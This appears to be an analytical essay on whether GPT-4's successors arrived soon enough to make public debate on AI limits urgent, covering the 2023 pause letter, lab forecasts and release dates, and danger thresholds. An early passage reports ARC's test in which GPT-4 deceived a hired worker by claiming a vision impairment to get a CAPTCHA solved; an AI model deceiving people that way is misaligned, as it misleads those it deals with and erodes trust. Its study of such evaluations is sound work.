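# Were GPT-4's More Dangerous Successors Close Enough to Make Public Discussion Urgent?

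## The question GPT-4's release raised

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. By the end of that month, thousands of researchers and executives had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models. The argument behind the letter was that GPT-4's successors would be more dangerous and might arrive soon, and that a society that put off discussing limits on AI would have none when it needed them. Every step of that argument was open to doubt in 2023, but much of it can be checked as of December 2026 because several generations of successors are in use. Some people inside the laboratories now make a similar argument about future models.

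### What GPT-4 could do

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that takes in text and images and answers in text. OpenAI tested it on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. But GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the practice site Leetcode. It also made up facts, could handle only a limited amount of text at once, and did not learn from experience.

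The tests for danger were mostly reassuring. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could save several hours of research into unconventional weapons compared with a search engine, but they could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Security experts found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, found the model ineffective at copying itself to new servers and acquiring resources on its own. In one of ARC's tests, however, it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

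So the alarm was mainly about GPT-4's successors. On 17 March 2023, Beth Barnes of ARC, whose evaluation team later became the organization METR, wrote in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* that current systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this "could change quickly".

OpenAI's own results gave that worry some support, because they showed that the company could forecast part of the effect of using more computing power. Its engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. C is the computing used in training, and L is the model's error at predicting a body of program code, which falls toward a floor, c, as C grows. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. A company with a curve like that has good reason to expect a bigger training run to produce a better model. But the curve could not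 predict which abilities would come with the lower error. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and it warned that stronger models often acquire new ones. The ones that concerned it most included making and acting on long-term plans and accumulating power and resources.

### The letter of 22 March 2023

The best-known response was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

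The central demand was that all laboratories stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and cover all the key actors. If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of models already on the market could continue.

The signatories' main stated reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people wanted machines to flood the world's information channels with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans. They wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They also quoted OpenAI, which had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, shortly before GPT-4's release, that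 "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to slow the growth of computing used for them. The signatories agreed and wrote that this point "is now".

They proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, marking of synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. In April the institute published a brief for governments, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Its seven recommendations, which Stein-Perlman (2023) listed in *FLI report*, also included regulating access to computing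 power and preventing leaks of models.

The letter did not define "powerful", as Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute replied two days later that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

The more than 1,100 first signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Some early signatures were false, and the institute tightened its checks. By September, the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

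In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report on early signatories of the letter, whom they contacted for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, so it doesn't show what the other 30,000 signatories expected. But at least some of the experts whose names gave the letter its weight saw the call for a pause mainly as a way to start a public discussion.

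### The argument for discussing limits at once

A discussion is a much smaller request than a pause, and many objections to the letter apply only to the pause. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because new applications were already helping people and because only governments could enforce a halt. Neither reason counts against a discussion. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, did not endorse the pause in its reply to Kahn but said it was helpful that people were starting to debate approaches to safety. Other critics thought the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company was not yet training GPT-5.

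Stripped of the pause, the argument has four premises:

1. GPT-4's successors will be more dangerous than GPT-4.
2. They may come soon.
3. Limits on AI take a long time to make.
4. Public discussion helps to make them.

The conclusion is that public discussion is urgent, meaning that delaying it would noticeably lower the chance of having limits in place before the danger arrives.

The institute made the same points more loosely in its answers to critics. It assumed that AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task was possible "sooner than many expected", but added that it might be wrong. It conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the letter would help to "channel the political will" for them. OpenAI's chief scientist took a related position in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected the next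 few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, worried that nobody was prepared, and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards were in place.

The urgency of public discussion depended on how soon a more dangerous successor would arrive compared with how long governments would need to write and enforce a good rule. If they could do it in a month, even an imminent successor would give little reason to hurry, but if they needed twenty years, there would be plenty of reason to hurry even with a successor fifteen years away.

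Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about danger needs tests of what new models can do and records of what they have done. Higher exam scores are weak evidence of danger, because safeguards can improve alongside ability. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5, yet OpenAI reported that it was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI also reported that users could still get around the safeguards with specially written prompts, so the model still had the ability to produce such content, and the danger depended on how well the safeguards worked.

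Evidence on how soon successors may come includes what laboratories announced compared with what they released, the dates researchers and forecasters gave when asked, trends in measured capability, and what laboratories observe of AI speeding up their own research. All of it is imperfect. The laboratories know most about the next model but have a financial interest in how people picture it, while outsiders with less at stake have limited information.

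The history of laws, treaties and technical standards shows how long it takes to set limits. In March 2023 there was little AI regulation to build on. As GBH reported in *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), the European Union was still negotiating its AI rules and the British government had just promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

Whether public discussion helps is the hardest of the four to test, because we can't observe how 2023 would have gone without the letter. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people and institutions could experience them, adapt and put regulation in place while the stakes were relatively low. On this view, societies learn more from using AI than from debating it in advance. A release can give the public something concrete to discuss, but OpenAI's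 own research suggests that it can also leave less time for the discussion. Before the launch, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong track records how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect "acceleration risk", its term for a race that erodes safety standards and brings powerful AI sooner. They predicted that holding the model back another six months would reduce the risk.

### Two meanings of "model limits"

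People use the phrase "model limits" for what a model cannot do and also for what it should not be allowed to do or become. The technical report's limitations section covers the first, listing invented facts, reasoning errors, and ignorance of most events after September 2021. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective on the series, credits OpenAI with setting a precedent by publishing such weaknesses alongside test scores and safety findings.

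The limits at issue in the 2023 argument are rules. Some rules govern how a finished model behaves. OpenAI had these in mind when it proposed public input on "hard bounds" in *How should AI systems behave*. It had them in mind again in May 2023, when it offered ten $100,000 grants in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. The pause letter's signatories wanted a stronger rule, about how capable a model may become and when a company may train it. Rules could also govern a model's release.

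What models cannot do still matters because it determines which rules are needed and when. Nobody needs a rule against an AI breaking into well-defended computer systems while no AI can do it. In 2023, the security experts' tests suggested that GPT-4 was nowhere near able to. By 2026, models had improved enough for a rule to apply. On 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It is an example of a danger threshold, which is a level of capability, named in advance by a laboratory or government, at which they treat a model as able to help cause severe harm.

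GPT-4's reported limitations are also an unreliable safeguard. ARC never tested the final version and could not train the versions it had for the task, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would need both. One specialist connected GPT-4 to chemistry databases, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers, which it used to find purchasable alternatives to a given compound. The example used a leukemia drug, but OpenAI noted that the same method could work for dangerous compounds. A model's reported limitations can therefore shrink after its release, even without a successor.

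### Why a timeline is not a date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability, so it is only meaningful if that level is specified. The term "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is not specific enough. OpenAI used it for systems "generally smarter than humans", while the Future of Life Institute meant systems competitive with the best humans at almost any task, which is a higher bar. Two people who expect the same progress can give dates ten years apart for AGI because they define it differently. A danger threshold is a better endpoint because it specifies the ability that matters and comes with some way of telling whether a model has it.

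A forecast also needs probabilities. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It gives the typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This trigger specifies an event, a probability and a period, and would be useless if any of them were missing.

An imaginary forecaster in March 2023 estimates when an AI will first be able to break into well-defended computer systems without expert help. She gives a 10% chance that it happens by the end of 2025, 25% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2050. Her median, the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2031. Her 80% interval, the range between her 10% and 90% dates, extends six years before the median and nineteen years after it.

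Real forecasts are often lopsided too. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the most likely year for AGI in the late 2020s, even for readers whose median estimate is later. The reasoning is that progress depends on growth in computing power and in how efficiently it is used. That growth is unusually fast this decade and will probably slow by the end of it, so the probability is concentrated early and then declines gradually over a long period.

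Suppose that serious public discussion of a limit on such systems begins in March 2023 and that the limit takes effect at the end of 2027, a lead time of a little under five years. Someone who has heard only the forecaster's median will think there are four years to spare, but her full forecast gives a one-in-four chance that the danger arrives before the limit does.

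## What the laboratories predicted, and when the successors came

Between spring 2023 and early 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic often spoke about when stronger AI would arrive, but they almost never gave probabilities for different dates. Sometimes they denied that a particular model was in training, and at other times they wrote that a much larger change "could" happen within some number of years. Enough models have come out since then to show how useful those statements were to someone in 2023 who wanted to know how soon stronger AI would arrive.

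### Altman's answer to the pause letter

On 13 April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter, Sam Altman told an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by video that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). The claim had some basis, because the bank Morgan Stanley had inferred in February from Nvidia's chip sales that GPT-5's training had begun, as The Decoder noted in *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

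Altman also complained that the letter ignored what OpenAI was doing "on top of GPT-4", which in his view raised "all sorts of safety issues". He probably meant plugins, which gave GPT-4 access to the internet and let it run code. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* pointed out that a company can make its technology more capable without giving it a higher version number.

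On 16 May, Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman answered that OpenAI was "not currently training what will be" GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He objected to a fixed-length pause and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would one day need to stop because it had found something it did not understand, but said it had not yet seen anything like that.

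In June, at an event in India, he said there was a lot of work to do before GPT-5. "We are nowhere close to it," he added.

These three statements covered only OpenAI, and only a model called GPT-5. Only the statement to the Senate covered a fixed period, which ended on 16 November 2023. Shortly before that date, at OpenAI's developer conference, Altman said the company still had "a lot" to figure out before it could train a model it would call GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023). On 13 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which he said that engineers were already working on GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) adds that he declined to give a release date.

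Work on a model can go on for months before the main training run, so the interview doesn't contradict what he told the Senate, but it does show how little the denial covered. OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the GPT-5 project had been "in the works for more than 18 months". PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* dates that report to 20 December 2024. If the *Journal* was right, the project had begun by about June 2023, the same month as the "nowhere close" remark.

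### Forecasts about more than the next model

At the same Senate hearing, Altman said that getting to artificial general intelligence "may take a long time, I'm not sure", but later said that more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away.

Six days later, OpenAI was a little more specific. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two cofounders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would exceed the skill of experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies of the day. They wanted an international authority to inspect any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit each year's growth in capability. They didn't want such rules for the models of 2023, whose risks they thought were comparable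 to those of other internet technologies.

OpenAI went further on 5 July, when Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off, but "we believe it could arrive this decade". They acknowledged in a footnote that the speed of progress over the next few years was very uncertain. OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. This promise is better evidence of what the company believed than the word "could", because keeping it would take computing power from other work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned.

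On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that AI might help people carry out biological attacks. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. They found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable safeguards, they would fill in all of them.

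That forecast specifies a capability, a period and a condition, and Amodei gave reasons for it. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, the low estimates give about 5.7-fold growth a year and the high ones 20-fold. Two years at the low rate gives a 32-fold increase, and three years at the high rate gives an 8,000-fold increase. Either would mean a far more powerful system, but the range is too wide to predict when a model will learn a particular dangerous skill. The forecast depended on the experts' tests for that.

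Amodei made a bolder prediction in a January 2025 essay defending American limits on chip exports to China. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares this with his prediction a month later of something similar "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The later prediction is more cautious about the near dates and, unlike almost everything else the laboratories published in this period, includes a latest date.

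### What came, and when

| Date | Event | Months after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | 18 |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | 23 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic first uses its ASL-3 safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 | 26 |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI first treats a model, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biological risk | 28 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 29 |
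| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it | 37 |

OpenAI released o1, its most important advance since GPT-4, eleven months before GPT-5. Anyone who took Altman's denials as a guide to the next big change would have been watching for GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years after them. The o1 model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, and it gets better results when it has more computing time to do so. OpenAI deliberately left it out of the GPT numbering, writing at the launch that o1 "represents a new level of AI capability" and that for this reason it was "resetting the counter back to 1", as Fortune (2024) reported.

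Independent tests show a clear improvement. According to Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, the model solved 82% of the hardest problems in a standard set of competition mathematics, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, solved 51%. On a practice version of a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1-preview scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 6%. OpenAI also raised its own risk rating for weapons to "medium" in o1's system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

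Meanwhile OpenAI was having trouble with Orion, the model that was supposed to be GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected it around the middle of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and the results fell short both times. It eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called OpenAI's "largest and best model for chat yet". The paper published with it at first said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. OpenAI deleted that line hours later, for reasons that Fortune (2025) could not establish. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

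By then Altman had changed what "GPT-5" meant. He announced that it would combine the GPT series with reasoning models like o1, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (2025). He said GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were "weeks/months" away. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days after the announcement. GPT-5 came out almost six months after it, on the day the programmer Simon Willison published his notes on GPT-5.

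Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, called the new plan a retreat and argued that more data and computing power alone "didn't even get us to GPT-5". He was right about Orion, a bigger model of the old kind that had disappointed its makers. But by February 2025 progress had moved to the other method, so a sceptic reassured by Orion's results would have been badly misled.

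"No GPT-5 soon" was therefore true only of a model with that name. Capability could still grow if OpenAI improved its models by a method that didn't require calling one GPT-5, or if other companies built stronger models. Altman could not have spoken for Google or Anthropic in April 2023. When he told the Senate that he had no plans to train GPT-5, Google was already developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to arrive later that year and to be Google's most powerful system to date. By mid-2024, Epoch AI's overall capability scores put Anthropic's best model slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

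Altman may not have meant to mislead anyone. He was answering a rumour about GPT-5, and in April 2023 he may not have known that a different approach would produce a more dangerous model first. In March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about GPT-5, he said that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first". That turned out to be the most informative thing he said about GPT-5, but few listeners could have guessed that one of those releases would matter more than Orion.

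### The first decisions about danger

Three decisions in 2025 and 2026 are more directly relevant to danger than release dates, because in each a laboratory accepted burdens or restrictions it had not accepted for earlier models.

Anthropic's came first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The relevant threshold for ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

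Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The groups were small, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. Even so, Anthropic found the result uncomfortably close to its threshold for requiring ASL-3 safeguards. On 22 May 2025, it announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. As a precaution, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

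OpenAI reached a similar position eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it can give meaningful help that enables novices, people with only basic training in a relevant field, to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI tested the agent on questions about the stages of making such a threat and on troubleshooting laboratory work. In February, the company had written that its models were "on the cusp" of this level. In July, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level, but would treat the agent as High and switch on the matching safeguards.

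At the 2023 hearing, Altman suggested that the ability to help create novel biological agents would be "a great threshold" for licensing models. That is a higher bar than the one OpenAI used in 2025, because its framework places help with novel agents at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI did not think its July 2025 model had reached that level, so the model would not have needed a licence on these grounds under Altman's proposal.

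Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The concern was computer security, for which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the policy did not require the restriction, which it made because of what the model had done in tests. One test was to turn flaws in the Firefox web browser, which its developers had since fixed, into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

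Two months later Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws really had jumped, to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Outsiders had now confirmed a substantial part of the danger that Anthropic described, which nobody had done for the biological decisions of 2025. But Anthropic hadn't named a level in advance, so nobody can say that the model crossed one.

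These decisions are imperfect markers of when danger arrived, because they depend on where a company sets its threshold and how much doubt it tolerates. A less cautious company could have released Opus 4 without the extra safeguards. The decisions are still much better markers than model names. By this measure, the danger that people worried about in March 2023 took 26 months to become serious enough for a developer to act on. A six-month pause starting with the letter would have ended 20 months before the developer acted.

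### How the statements scored

In the table below, a forecast counts as early if its date passed before the event happened, and as late if the event happened before the forecast period began.

| Statement | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, April 2023: GPT-5 not in training and not "for some time" | GPT-5 came out 28 months later, o1 after 17 | Right about the name; "some time" is too vague to score |
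| Altman, May 2023: no plans to train GPT-5 within six months | In November OpenAI was working on GPT-5 but still had problems to solve before training it | Right, on the public evidence |
| Altman, June 2023: "nowhere close" to GPT-5 | GPT-5 came out 26 months later, o1 after 15 | Right about the name, misleading about capability |
| OpenAI, May 2023: AI beyond experts in most domains "conceivable" within ten years | The period ends in May 2033 | Too vague to score |
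| OpenAI, July 2023: superintelligence "could" arrive this decade | The decade has three to four years left | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, July 2023: substantial risk in two to three years that AI could supply every missing step for a biological attack | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with such weapons after 22 months; OpenAI took similar precautions after almost 24 | Right about the risk, late by about two months; the full ability remains unproven |
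| Microsoft's reported expectation: GPT-5 around mid-2024 | Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 in August 2025 | Early by about a year |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026–2027 | The period ends in December 2027 | Still open |
| Altman, February 2025: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 "weeks/months" away | 15 days and almost six months | Right |

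A forecast that something is "conceivable" or "could" happen is not false if it does not happen. OpenAI's two 2023 posts on superintelligence showed little more than that the company took the possibility seriously. "Could" fits both a 5% and a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030, but those chances would justify very different amounts of preparation.

Anthropic made the forecast, through Amodei's testimony, and also took the decision that seemed to confirm it. A company that has warned Congress about biological weapons may be quicker than others to see signs of that danger. OpenAI's decision eight weeks later eases this worry somewhat, since OpenAI used its own tests and its own definition. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor take the same step, so the two decisions were not fully independent. Amodei described what might happen without safeguards, and both companies added safeguards,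 so the absence of an AI-assisted attack does not count against his forecast.

Amodei's 2025 forecast is harder to judge. As of December 2026, AI is better than almost everyone at mathematics and many kinds of programming, but "almost all things" is a much wider claim with no agreed test. The likelier dates he gave will not have passed for another year, and his second version extends to 2030.

### The months between finishing a model and releasing it

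Release dates also mislead because a model can exist for months before the public gets it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI released it about seven months later. Altman wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving the model before release, and more than 50 outside experts took part.

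The extra time made GPT-4 safer, but it also meant that the public was discussing old technology. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for about three months. By the time the pause letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI could have been working on another model for seven months. Altman said that the company had not started on GPT-5, but nobody outside the company could check.

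A government that wanted a rule on which models may be released had 18 months between GPT-4 and o1, but it had less time for a rule on which models may be trained. If o1 spent as long in testing as GPT-4 had, the finished model would have existed by February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release. If training also took three months, the rule would have had to be in force by November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release. These durations are assumptions, but for any model, someone who estimates the time available for a training rule from the gap between releases will overestimate it by at least the length of the testing period.

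Some dangers also begin before a model is released. Thieves can steal a finished model while the laboratory is still testing it, and employees may use it inside the company months before customers can. In such cases, the risk has existed for some time before outsiders learn of it from the release.

At the Senate hearing, Altman defended OpenAI's policy of gradual release. He said that building a very powerful system "in secret and then dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. Gradual release helps if each step is small. It helps less if a laboratory keeps a finished model secret for seven months, and least when that model is a big improvement on the last one.

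A company can shorten the time a model stays secret without shortening its tests, by announcing the model before releasing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The public learned in April 2026 what the model could do, and on 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to general users, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That gave everyone else about two months' notice, which was better than none but short for repairing software and far too short for writing a law.

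### What the laboratories knew and what they wanted

The people who made these statements had information the public lacked. Altman knew whether a training run was under way. Amodei had seen the results of six months of unpublished tests concerning biological weapons and had briefed officials on them in private. An insider is the best available source for claims about a company's own current work and results.

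Insiders were much less reliable at predicting how future work would turn out. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was still wrong about Orion by many months. Earlier, OpenAI had worked on Arrakis, a model that would have made ChatGPT cheaper to run, but dropped it by mid-2023 after it failed to meet expectations, according to a report in The Information that Fortune (2023) summarised. This disappointed some Microsoft executives, who had hoped OpenAI would produce new models quickly. Altman told the *Financial Times* in November 2023 that it was hard to predict exactly how GPT-5 would be better than GPT-4. He had also said there was no guarantee the project would work.

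The laboratories' motives could lead them to give release dates that were too late or too early. In April and May 2023, OpenAI was facing calls for a moratorium and questions from senators, and saying that GPT-5 was distant made a moratorium look unnecessary. By November the company was unprofitable and seeking more money from Microsoft. Altman discussed raising it in the same interview in which he disclosed that work on GPT-5 had begun. When o1 came out, OpenAI was trying to raise billions more. A company seeking investment has reason to make its next model sound close and impressive. Competition can also change the actual schedule. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

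Amodei had political aims as well as commercial ones. In his 2023 testimony, he asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips and to require safety tests for new models, and the January 2025 forecast supported his case for export controls. A near date makes such policies more urgent. Strict rules can also benefit companies that are already large, and at the May hearing Marcus warned that heavy requirements might only "keep out the little players".

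Self-interest alone is not a good reason to dismiss a forecast. Amodei told the Senate that strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, which a company interested only in selling more AI would be unlikely to say. He also described the tests behind his biological forecast and gave a period short enough for it to be proved wrong. Altman's denials were accurate as far as anyone can tell, but he had good reason to word them carefully. A senator who wanted to know how much time there was would have done better to ask him what OpenAI's most capable internal system could do that GPT-4 could not, and when he expected that to change.

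## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say about arrival dates

Thousands of researchers and forecasters have also estimated when AI will match or beat human workers. Unlike Altman and Amodei, they usually gave probabilities. Their median dates range from 2030 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from how the organisers worded the questions.

### The largest survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals were surveyed about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares their answers with those of 738 researchers who took a very similar survey in summer 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

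The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to leave out tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

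Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve for 2023 reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, compared with 2029 and 2060 for the 2022 curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so the dates depend partly on the analyst.

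The date shifted by 13 years in little more than one year, after moving by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation, although the survey cannot prove it. The 2023 wave drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the old ones. Individual answers varied as widely as before.

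About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, according to the *FAQ* on its method by AI Impacts, the research project that runs it. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation simply as "the future of AI progress". Some bias remained, but part of it made the forecast date later, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI sooner than others and were less likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and considers them rough estimates.

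AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the expected dates moved earlier again. Even these answers predate the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines being able to do every task. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

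It is hard to make sense of these answers together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it isn't clear what occupation could be left for people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, write that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the question told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", exactly as the question about tasks did. (RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review, which its researchers then checked.)

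Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks mentioned science continuing without disruption. Before the question about all labour, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a job that is so hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date than they would if they were thinking about "tasks" in general.

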